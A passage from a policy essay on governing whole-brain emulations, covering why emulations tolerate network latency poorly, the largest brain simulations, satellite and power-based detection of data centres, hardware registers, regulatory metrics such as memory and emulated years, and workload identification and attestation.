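An owner might try to avoid the wait by letting each site calculate ahead and fix its mistakes afterwards. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, built a simulator that does this over short periods, synchronising its machines only once every several steps. If a spike arrives late, the software returns the affected neuron to a saved state and recalculates from there. If the neuron turns out not to have fired, the software sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the spike it sent earlier. In simulations of a marmoset's brain on up to 174 nodes, the simulator ran up to 1.4 times faster than the one it was based on.

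The method would not work over the internet. Covering a 100-millisecond delay in real time means saving 1,000 past steps for every neuron. The simplest neurons need about three numbers, or 12 bytes, per step, which comes to roughly a petabyte for the whole brain, while the central estimate for the entire emulation is only 1.6 petabytes. Most of the early results would also be wrong. With about 2,000 synapses per neuron and one spike per second on each, a neuron receives about 200 spikes in 100 milliseconds, so nearly every neuron with inputs from another site would need recalculating.

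The owner could also let spikes arrive late. The emulation would run in real time, but signals between its regions would take perhaps ten times longer than in the original brain. It would no longer be a faithful copy, and it might not work at all.

Waiting is already a problem inside a single supercomputer. When Lober and colleagues profiled a model of the macaque visual cortex, they found that most of the communication time was spent waiting for the slowest machine, and much less was due to the network itself. Different machines in different buildings, some of them shared with other users, would probably vary more in speed and so wait longer.

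### The largest runs so far

The largest brain simulations have each run on one supercomputer with a purpose-built network, and they still run much slower than real time. The first two rows of the table cover simulations on Japan's K computer and come from a survey by Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*.

| Model | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
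| Spiking network | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 2,482 |
| Network with distance-based wiring | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 322 |
| Human-scale Digital Brain | 3,503 nodes with 14,012 graphics processors | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
| Detailed mouse cortex | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Up to 32 |
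| CerebroSim | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not stated |

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes the Digital Brain, a simulation that uses simple integrate-and-fire neurons. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times per second on average, and 118.8 seconds at 30 times per second. The processors exchanged spikes after every millisecond of brain activity, and no node could start the next step until the slowest had finished. To reduce traffic, the team put strongly connected neurons on the same processor and sent messages between distant groups of processors through a few "bridge" processors.

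*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), a commentary on the work, explains why such measures are necessary. Neuron updates are easy to divide among processors, but communication between them quickly becomes the larger load.

By a rough calculation, if this model's nodes had stood in separate buildings and waited 100 milliseconds at each exchange, simulating one second of brain activity would have taken at least 100 seconds, and about 165 if the waiting and the computing did not overlap. Latency alone would therefore have made this already slow run take less than three times as long. But the nodes also sent each other between 0.8 and 1.4 gigabytes per second, according to the 2023 paper. Their 200-gigabit links could easily carry that. Over the internet, each four-processor node would have needed a connection of roughly 6 to 11 gigabits per second.

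The 2025 mouse cortex simulation modelled far fewer neurons than the Digital Brain, but in far more detail. It covered 86 connected brain regions, according to the Allen Institute, which led the project with Japan's University of Electro-Communications. Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron consisted of hundreds of interacting compartments, and that one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to simulate. Because of that detail, each node held only about 60 neurons, compared with some six million per processor in the Digital Brain. Arkhipov thought that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the full machine. If a faithful human emulation needs this much detail, hiding one by spreading it over many small sites is not a realistic worry.

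The CerebroSim run of September 2026, the largest by number of synapses, needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Those nodes have about 2.65 petabytes in total, close to the 2.7 petabytes estimated for the detailed scenario. Spreading the model over four times as many nodes, 18,432, made it almost four times faster, at 94 per cent efficiency. A half-brain model on the same nodes reached only 71 per cent, because each node had so little left to compute that it finished before its messages arrived and had to wait. Dividing a brain more finely runs into limits even when a message takes a microsecond. The computation took about 2,900 seconds, but without a figure for how much brain activity that covered, nobody can compare its speed with that of other runs.

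### Why none of these models is a particular person

Lu and colleagues based the Digital Brain on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the paper's corresponding author. From the scans they estimated how many neurons each three-millimetre cube of tissue contains and how likely it is to connect to each of the others. The software then drew the individual connections at random from those probabilities. An average cube of cortex in the model holds more than 800,000 neurons, and MRI cannot show which of them connect to which.

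The team then adjusted the strength of the synapses in a smaller model, with 200 million neurons, until its activity matched blood-oxygen signals from the same person's scanner sessions. They drew the values for the full model from the resulting distributions. The average correlation with the scanner signals was 0.93 when the volunteer was resting and 0.53 when he was rating pictures. But a great many different wirings could produce similar blood-flow patterns. The model also leaves out the delays between neurons and the changes in synapses that underlie learning. Under the definition used by Zanichelli and colleagues, it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

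The same applies to the other two runs. CerebroSim's wiring also comes from MRI-based probabilities, and its synapses never change, because its developers thought there was too little evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the mouse model lacks plasticity and the effects of neuromodulators, and that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or inaccurate.

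Because the wiring is random, CerebroSim, like Izhikevich's program, can rebuild connections instead of storing them, which saves memory. A pseudo-random number generator always turns the same starting number, or seed, into the same sequence, so when a neuron fires, the software can use a seed to recover that neuron's targets and the strengths and delays of its connections. On 144 nodes covering 0.78 per cent of the brain's regions, a more compact index reduced memory use to 65 per cent of the baseline, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 21.8 per cent. If this worked for emulations, the cluster for one person could shrink to perhaps a third of its size.

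A 64-bit seed can generate at most 2⁶⁴ different networks, a tiny fraction of the ways 86 billion neurons could connect, so there is effectively no chance that one of them matches a particular person's wiring. If the emulation learns, the synapses that change with experience also no longer have the strengths the seed would give them.

A compromise might be to store the strong synapses and replace the many weak ones with randomly generated ones. That would be less drastic than pruning them, but the same question remains open: how much of a person the weak synapses hold.

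### Why language models tolerate distance better

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If an owner splits the model across four sites in a chain, data passes through the chain once per token. At 100 milliseconds per link, each token takes about 0.4 seconds, which is slow but usable, and the sites can work on other requests in the meantime. An emulation, by contrast, needs between 1,000 and 10,000 exchanges for every second of thought.

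Developers can also train a language model at several sites that each run many steps separately and only occasionally combine their results. An emulation cannot be split this way, because what a neuron does next depends on spikes that other neurons fired a few milliseconds earlier.

### When a slow, scattered emulation would still be useful

An emulation split across many small sites would be nearly useless for work. At a hundredth of normal speed, it would need more than a month to work an eight-hour day. The chips could not run other emulations while idle, because their memory would be full. To match the output of one real-time emulation, an owner would need a hundred split ones, or two million H100s. A regulator can therefore largely ignore split emulations when limiting how many emulations run and how fast, or when stopping one actor from holding most of them.

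Stopping every unauthorised emulation would be harder, because some uses need only a little of a person's time. Someone who had stolen a copy might want a password, a trade secret or a confession. An hour of questioning would take just over four days at a hundredth of normal speed, and six weeks at a thousandth. At $2 per H100 per hour, the rent would be $4 million or $40 million respectively, which a government could pay if the person's information were valuable enough. Running slowly would not protect the emulation either, because an hour of pain would still feel like an hour if its simulated surroundings slowed down equally.

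A slow emulation could also run on cheaper hardware and would need less bandwidth between sites. At a hundredth of real-time speed, the synapses' memory traffic across all the sites would fall from 11 petabytes per second to 110 terabytes per second, so the owner could keep much of the emulation in ordinary DRAM. The spike traffic between sites in the earlier example would fall from 300 gigabits per second to about 3.

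All of this assumes that one emulation needs thousands of chips. If 15 H100s are enough, two ordinary eight-chip servers could hold it, and its owner would have no reason to split it across sites.

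## Could the hardware be detected?

To control emulations, a government would first have to find the machines that run them. An emulation that runs at a useful speed has to run on machines in one place or a very few, and those machines need electricity and cooling. Researchers already search for large AI data centres, and their experience gives a rough idea of how big a site must be before outsiders notice it.

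### How people find AI sites today

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, staff usually start with a news report, a company announcement or an existing list, then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

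Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators beside it, and an electrical substation nearby. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Air-quality permits are another source of evidence, because diesel generators normally need one and the application often gives their number and size.

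This method still misses a lot. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 79 per cent). Many of the missing sites are under 100 megawatts. Some large sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard building, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

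Infrared satellites could also detect a working data centre, which may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Electricity records could also help, because most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, while a data centre's demand stays nearly flat (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have nearly flat demand, and electricity companies would have to share their records.

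Investigators can also follow the purchases. Chip makers and server companies know whom they sold to, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests also asking the suppliers of the many other specialised parts that a data centre needs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is fifty times the central estimate for one emulation. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and sales records do not show where smuggled chips end up.

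People who work on a site may report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes interviewing hardware sellers, data-centre operators and cooling technicians, and protecting whistleblowers. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so a report is less likely. Emulations might add a witness that AI training lacks. If someone ran a copy of a person without consent, and the copy could reach anyone outside, the person copied would have a strong reason to report it.

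### How much power each size needs

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, but a site must also power the rest of each server, the network and the cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre at peak draws 2.44 times as much power as its accelerators alone, which would be about 1.7 kilowatts per H100. That ratio comes mostly from a newer Nvidia system, so it is only approximate for the H100. Koopmanschap and Barten use a lower figure of about 1 kilowatt for each H100 with its share of the server. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 30 per cent as the typical overhead for cooling and other losses, which would bring this to 1.3 kilowatts.

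The table applies both figures to the three reference sizes for one emulation. The comparison with homes uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gigawatt supplies about a million American homes.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the whole site | Similar to | Visible signs from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 to 26 kilowatts | 20 to 26 homes | None |
| 1,250 | 1.6 to 2.1 megawatts | About 2,000 homes | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
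| 20,000 | 26 to 34 megawatts | About 30,000 homes | Large cooling plant on an unusually small building |

These are peak figures. The site might draw somewhat less power, because an emulation needs many of its chips for their memory rather than their arithmetic.

A site with 20,000 H100s would use about a fifth as much power as one building at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, because the equipment needed to remove that much heat looks out of place on a small building. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts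 in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses a higher threshold. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. The two figures probably differ because they apply to different tasks: recognising a data centre in a picture of the right place is easier than finding one somewhere in a country. Analysts could therefore probably confirm a 30-megawatt emulation site once a tip or a purchase record had pointed them to it, but they might not discover it from images alone.

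Electricity records would shorten the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. A government could plausibly check every site that large on its territory, even including smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Hardware that uses 100 kilowatts would be harder to find this way, because the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of similar size.

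A site with 1,250 H100s is much harder to pick out. It needs cooling equipment like that on supermarkets and mid-sized offices, and its power use would be normal for a large hospital. Fifteen H100s use less power than many shops, so investigators would have to find them through sales records or an informant.

### A register of clusters above 16 H100s

Because small sites have no clear physical signs, some researchers would require owners to declare their hardware. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, run by a coalition led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from developing AI far more capable than people. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, open to inspectors. Each government would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, number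 and, where available, serial numbers of the chips.

The limit of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the treaty bans training, would take about two years on 16 H100s. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think that finding clusters below 100 may become quite difficult. They would give authorities one day to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. On that schedule, a cluster for one emulation of the central size would be registered within a day, and a 1,250-chip cluster within ten days.

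Scher and colleagues chose their limit with AI training in mind, but it also rules out any emulation that stores individual synapses in the fast memory of an unregistered cluster:

16 H100s × 80 gigabytes = 1.28 terabytes

1.28 terabytes ÷ 170 trillion synapses ≈ 0.06 bits per synapse

Even at a quarter of a bit per synapse, the lowest theoretical estimate, storing the synapses' strengths would take four times the limit, without counting the wiring. The central estimate for one emulation is 1.6 petabytes, 1,250 times the limit.

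This result depends on counting memory as well as arithmetic. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that spreading AI training over many small sites weakens detection, though it costs the developer more. He recommended that registers also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The current text of Scher and colleagues' proposal counts both memory and arithmetic.

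A memory limit suits emulations even better than it suits AI training, because an owner can reduce an emulation's arithmetic far more easily than its memory. An emulation that needed 15 H100s for its arithmetic would fall just under an arithmetic limit, but at one byte per synapse it would need 78 times the memory limit. At a thousandth of real time, the central version would need the arithmetic of only about ten H100s but would still need its full 1.6 petabytes of memory.

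Spreading the hardware across many sites would not solve the owner's problem either. Keeping every site below the memory limit would take at least 1,250 sites, so the owner would have to divide individual brain areas between sites. If the sites communicated over the internet, the emulation could run a thousand times slower than real time. The sites would also count as one cluster under Scher and colleagues' definition, which includes chips that work together over a network.

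### What ordinary servers change

The proposed memory limit covers only accelerators. It doesn't count DRAM, where ordinary servers keep their data, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave general-purpose processors for further research. The limit would therefore miss an emulation if it could run on ordinary servers.

A large server today could plausibly have 2 terabytes of DRAM and read it at half a terabyte per second. Eight hundred of them could store the central version of an emulation, but reading the data fast enough would be harder. With half the synapses pruned, an emulation running in real time would generate about 5.5 petabytes of memory traffic per second if each neuron fired once per second. The servers could supply at most 0.4 petabytes per second, so the emulation would run at no more than 7 per cent of real-time speed. If they lost as much speed on scattered data as djbinder expects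 accelerators to lose, it would run at one or two per cent, and the servers' processors might slow it further.

Running an emulation in real time would take at least 11,000 such servers. At roughly a kilowatt each, they would draw 11 megawatts before cooling, which is again in the range where analysts expect to recognise a data centre. On ordinary servers, the register would therefore mainly miss slow emulations, which matter chiefly to a government that wants to prevent every unauthorised copy.

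A regulator could close part of the gap by counting DRAM too. The limit could be much higher than 1.28 terabytes, because storing even one byte per synapse takes 100 terabytes, more than most small businesses have in linked machines. The rule would still cover cloud companies, banks and other operators of large ordinary data centres, most of whom have nothing to do with emulations. Inspectors would spend most of their time on harmless sites unless they could tell what the machines were running.

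### One operator or many

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many people contribute their own hardware and no central body coordinates them. An authority that discovers distributed training can order the organisation to stop, but with decentralised training there may be no single party to order. Kryś and colleagues warn that the same could become true of running models.

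Folding@Home, a volunteer computing project that simulates proteins, has been cited as a precedent for pooling hardware on a large scale. At its peak it had about 280,000 graphics processors, 14 times the number of chips in the central estimate for an emulation. But volunteers' computers can work on separate pieces of a protein problem and send back the results later. The parts of a brain cannot be simulated separately in this way, so a volunteer network is unlikely to host a single emulation.

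A decentralised population of whole emulations is easier to imagine. If a finished emulation leaked, separate owners could each run a copy on their own machines, and finding one owner would not lead investigators to the rest. How serious this is depends on how much hardware a copy needs. If it needs 20,000 H100s, the owners would be companies, governments or extremely rich people, but if it needs only 15, they could include anyone with about half a million dollars. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing an AI model does not by itself let more people use it at scale, because they would still need large clusters of specialised hardware. If the central estimate is right, the argument is stronger for emulations, because even a single copy needs a large cluster.

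### Years of exposure

AI training runs usually end within months, but an emulation used as a worker, or to continue a person's life, might run for years. Rahman points out that the longer an operation lasts, the more likely it is to be detected. For example, if a site has a 2 per cent chance of discovery each month, the authorities would have an 8 per cent chance of finding it within four months and a 70 per cent chance within five years. Renting 20,000 H100s for a year at $2 per hour each would also cost about $350 million, which auditors and tax officials would have many chances to notice.

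Each year a site runs brings new employees, contractors and accounts, any of which might expose it. Another year of satellite images is less useful, because a building that looks like an ordinary server room this year will probably look the same next year. A cluster of 15 H100s needs almost no staff and would cost about $260,000 a year to rent, so it could run for a long time without attracting attention. Time therefore helps investigators most with large sites, which they are already most likely to find.

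Tracking chips before anyone can run an emulation may make the hardware easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if officials track every new chip from the factory onwards, they need to search only for chips that left before tracking began. Governments that started a register now would have years to account for those older chips, many of which would wear out or become obsolete in the meantime.

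Large populations of emulations would be the easiest to find. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson expects most of them to live in a few very dense cities. Living close together shortens communication delays, which matter more the faster emulations think. Hanson's typical emulation thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, so a delay of 100 milliseconds would feel like 100 seconds. At five times human speed, which djbinder thinks is about the most that today's connections between chips allow, the same delay would feel like half a second. Emulations on current hardware would therefore have much less reason to crowd together.

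However, a large population of emulations would not be hard to find even if each ran at its own site. A hundred emulations of the central size would need two million H100s and 2.6 to 3.4 gigawatts of power. xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expected to be the most powerful AI data centre of 2026, has the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. Housing all hundred together would take a larger site than that, and giving each its own site would mean building, powering and staffing a hundred data centres of about 30 megawatts each.

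## What would a regulator measure?

Once inspectors have found a site, they need to hold its owner to a rule based on a quantity they can check. Existing AI laws use training compute, but someone who runs a copied emulation may never need any. A regulator would have to choose another quantity and find a way to measure it on someone else's machines.

### What the law counts today

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer. The European Commission can change that threshold or designate a model on other grounds, according to its *Article 51* page.

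California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model" with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and almost the same definitions, and the final version kept them, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November, the state announced a team to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

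None of these laws sets a threshold for the compute used to run a system. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, Ansari (2026) found that a revoked American executive order and Britain's non-statutory code also lack one.

Emulations also fit the definitions badly. In both states a frontier model must be a "foundation model", meaning its developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to many tasks. An emulated person could do many tasks, but a scan of one brain is hardly a broad data set, and nobody designed the brain. A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained such a model or begun to, so a person who only runs a stolen emulation isn't one. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models, and universities may well do much of the early work on emulations.

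An emulation might still come under these laws by accident. If researchers fitted their model by simulating synapses molecule by molecule, the fitting would take 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP by djbinder's rough estimates. That could count as training, but only for the team that did the fitting. Lawyers could also argue that an emulation that learns is in training for as long as it runs. However, the state laws count modifications that "the developer applies" to a model, and an emulated person forming a memory doesn't fit that wording well.

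California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Outsiders should also be able to verify who is covered by a rule for emulations.

### Why a running total would misfire

A legislature could extend the threshold to running compute, so that an emulation came under the law once its total passed 10²⁶ FLOP. How soon that happened would depend mostly on which hardware estimate is right:

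| Arithmetic for one emulation in real time | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's figure for matching the brain's performance) | 320 years | 3,200 years |
| 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (detailed scenario, event-driven) | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (detailed scenario, every synapse updated at every step) | 8 days | 83 days |

The last two rows describe the same model of the same brain and differ only in software. The better program delays the legal trigger by five years without changing what the emulation can do.

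The total computation used to train an AI model is a rough guide to what the model can do, but running an emulation for longer mainly makes it older. At 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, one emulation running for five years uses as much computation as ten thousand running for under five hours, though the first might be a person continuing their life after death and the others a workforce created overnight. Because each new owner's total would start at zero, owners could also avoid the threshold by passing copies around, unless the regulator could trace each copy's history.

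### Four other things to count

**Sustained FLOP/s**, the obvious replacement because it measures a rate instead of a total, is a poor guide to how many brains are running. CerebroSim, the human-scale simulation with 100 trillion synapses, sustained 24.4 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). The detailed mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku sustained an estimated 7.3 petaFLOP/s with 26 billion synapses. The human-scale model had nearly 4,000 times as many synapses but performed little more than three times as many operations per second, because the two differed so much in biological detail and probably in speed. The machines CerebroSim used have a combined peak of about 2,200 petaFLOP/s, so a regulator who went by the peak would have overstated the work by a factor of about 90.

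**Memory** is a steadier measure because it does not depend on how fast an emulation runs, and inspectors can work out a site's capacity by counting chips. Copies of the same person could share some memory, but only the 4 of the 16 bytes per synapse that record the wiring would be the same in every copy, so sharing would save at most a quarter.

**The number of emulations**, the unit most people would choose, is ambiguous because it could mean how many are running at once or how many emulated people exist. An owner with enough chips to run ten at a time could keep a thousand in ordinary storage and run each for an hour in turn. Swapping one in requires loading 80 gigabytes onto each of 20,000 chips, which takes less than two minutes at a gigabyte per second per chip.

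**Emulated years per calendar year** is the number of running emulations multiplied by their speed. Rotating copies does not change it, and better software changes it only if the owner uses the savings to run more or faster emulations. It is the natural measure for limiting how many emulations run and how fast, but nobody can determine it by looking at a building or reading a power meter.

Hardware does put a ceiling on it, though. Take a site with 200,000 H100s and the central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation. Arithmetic at real time takes roughly 10,000 chips per emulation, and djbinder's limit on speed is about five times real time. With *n* emulations running at *s* times real time, the owner faces three constraints:

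*n* ≤ 200,000 ÷ 20,000 = 10 (memory)

*n* × *s* ≤ 200,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20 (arithmetic)

*s* ≤ 5 (updating neurons and exchanging spikes)

| Emulations running | Fastest speed for each | Emulated years per calendar year | What stops the owner going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times real time | 5 | Speed limit |
| 4 | 5 times real time | 20 | Speed limit and arithmetic |
| 5 | 4 times real time | 20 | Arithmetic |
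| 10 | 2 times real time | 20 | Memory and arithmetic |
| 20 | Cannot run | None | Memory |

So the owner can run more emulations by slowing each one down, but only between four and ten. Some chips are idle if there are fewer than four, and copies beyond ten do not fit at any speed. The arithmetic figure is for an unpruned brain, so a pruned one could probably run somewhat faster.

A regulator who knew only the number of chips could calculate a worst case of ten emulations at five times real time, or 50 emulated years per year. This is a reliable upper bound only if the regulator knows how much memory one emulation takes. The same site could hold 160 emulations if one byte per synapse is enough, but only four if nothing can be pruned. Any legal limit would need revising once there was a working emulation to measure.

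To stop every unauthorised emulation, a regulator would measure the memory of each linked group of machines, because that determines whether an emulation could fit. Emulated years are a better measure for the other two aims, limiting the total amount of emulation and keeping one actor from holding most of it. In practice, the regulator would probably set those limits in emulated years and enforce them through memory.

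### Telling an emulation from other work

A site's computing capacity only sets an upper limit on the emulations it could run. Most sites big enough for an emulation will be running language models, and a regulator would want to know which ones are running something else.

Cloud companies are in a good position to find out what their machines are being used for, because a customer who rents them controls only the software. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how much a provider can learn from nine built-in readings on Nvidia chips, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use, taken once a second. The readings don't include the customer's code or data. Using 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, they built a program that separates AI training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

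An owner who runs their own data centre could falsify those readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. From five seconds of recording, their program could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models it had no earlier examples of. Using the probe requires physical access to the hardware, and probably inspectors on site.

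Neither study tested a brain simulation. Rahman and Tajdari's non-AI examples include simulations of moving bodies, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Of Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 examples, the closest to a brain simulation are multiplication by a sparse (mostly zero) matrix and reads and writes at random memory addresses. Both resemble the delivery of spikes. Either study's program would most likely label an emulation as non-AI work, the category an AI inspector has least reason to look into. Both studies also used Nvidia graphics chips, whereas CerebroSim ran on Arm processors.

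Researchers could add emulations to the categories, and there are some physical signs to look for:

- **Message size.** In CerebroSim's model, a spike message averages 357 bytes, and each process sends messages to about 19,000 others. Network links work best with packets of several kilobytes, so messages this small would use only about 4.4 per cent of the bandwidth. AI training mostly moves large blocks of numbers in a regular pattern. A cloud company could see the difference at its own network switches. But the developers of CerebroSim bundle small messages into larger packets precisely because the small ones are slow, so good software weakens the sign.
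- **Changing memory.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests detecting training by checking whether a model's weights change in memory, a method it puts less than three years away. A language model in ordinary use has fixed weights. An emulation's synapses change whenever spikes arrive, so it would stand out from inference, but an inspector might mistake it for training or for a weather model.
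- **A rhythm in the power supply.** If the chips pause at each 0.1-millisecond step to exchange spikes, their current might pulse at 10 kilohertz when the emulation runs in real time, which is within the probe's range, and at 20 kilohertz when it runs at double speed. That would reveal the speed as well as the type of work. It is only a prediction, and the chip's power circuits or overlapping work might smooth the pulse away.

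Scientists already run human-scale simulations with randomly generated wiring, and a regulator could use these to train a classifier. But the classifier may not be able to tell them from an emulation of a real person, because both can use the same equations, chips and kind of traffic. The amount of stored data might help, since random wiring can be regenerated instead of stored, although a laboratory that chose to store it would look no different from one running an emulation. An inspector has to see where the wiring came from to know whether the machine is emulating a real person.

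*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) suggests a way around part of this problem. It compares a chip's current with the work its operator has declared. One of its detectors learns without examples of training, evasion or non-AI work, so it has to look for departures from the declared work. Applying this method to emulations would not require knowing in advance what an emulation's current looks like. An operator who declared that a cluster was serving a language model would have to explain any pattern that did not match.

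### What a chip could sign

Attestation would give inspectors direct evidence of what software a chip has loaded. A chip that supports it runs a program in a sealed area of the hardware and signs a report of what it loaded, using a key that the operator cannot read. The regulator then compares the report with a list of programs. Ansari notes that Nvidia has publicly documented the technology for its H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four large AI providers he examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offers it to customers of its models.

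A list of permitted programs could work, but a list of forbidden emulations would be useless, because changing one synapse in the file changes the fingerprint that the chip signs. Licensed software could also keep a signed count of its time steps. At 0.1 milliseconds per step, an emulated year is about 316 billion steps, so the count would show how much emulated time had passed, the one quantity that outsiders cannot otherwise see. The emulation's memories would change every day, but the regulator would need to approve only the starting file and the program, and then follow a chain of signed records.

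Signed reports cover only the chips that produce them. If the owner of 200,000 H100s could account for only 180,000, then on the central estimate the other 20,000 could hold an emulation, so a regulator could tolerate a gap of just under 10 per cent. If one emulation needs only 1,250 chips, the gap has to be below 0.6 per cent, which leaves little room for broken machines, repairs and honest mistakes.

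### Twenty mechanisms built for AI

Ansari's survey, published in September 2026, is the fullest list of tools for governing AI models in use. It covers twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is truthful, and seven for enforcement. Fifteen already have a commercial basis, meaning at least one major provider uses the underlying technology in a product. Two are near-term, two need years of research, and one is speculative. Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

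The survey does not consider emulations. Sorting the mechanisms by whether they depend on how a language model works gives this rough division:

| Would it carry over to emulations? | Mechanisms | With a commercial basis for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with little change | Checking customers' identity, tracking where work runs, licensing each deployment, restricting its location, capping use, suspending it, attestation, signed certificates for outputs, power monitoring | 6 of 9 |
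| Only after redesign | Metering use, mathematical proofs of correct computation, signing the model's calls to other software, reporting ability tests, filtering outputs, limiting permitted actions, isolating the tools it uses | 6 of 7 |
| No | Logging which parts of a model are active, counting cached and reasoning tokens, logging citations, reading the model's written reasoning | 3 of 4 |

The mechanisms that deal with the customer and the machine, rather than the model, carry over best. Metering needs a new unit, because providers bill for tokens and an emulation's owner would be using emulated time. Power monitoring may be easier than it is for AI. Ansari rates power monitoring for AI as speculative because no provider reports the energy used by each request, but if an emulation occupied a whole cluster, the cluster's power meter would measure little else.

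Ansari also rated every mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, and found that the toolkit works best against ordinary users with few resources. Against a state that runs models on its own machines, he rated three of the twenty mechanisms partial and the other seventeen inadequate. Most of the mechanisms depend on a company between the user and the hardware, and such a state doesn't need one.

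The three partially effective measures would probably work less well for emulations. Caps on use retain some effect in Ansari's ratings because a state that wants to reach commercial scale still has to go through a provider's platform, but a state that keeps emulations for its own purposes has nothing to sell and so doesn't need one. Signatures on a model's calls to other software would reveal little about how many emulations exist. Attestation could still help if the state used foreign chips and had not obtained the manufacturer's keys. Otherwise, inspectors would have to count the memory in the building, which they could do only if the state let them in.

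## Could people be kept from using the hardware?

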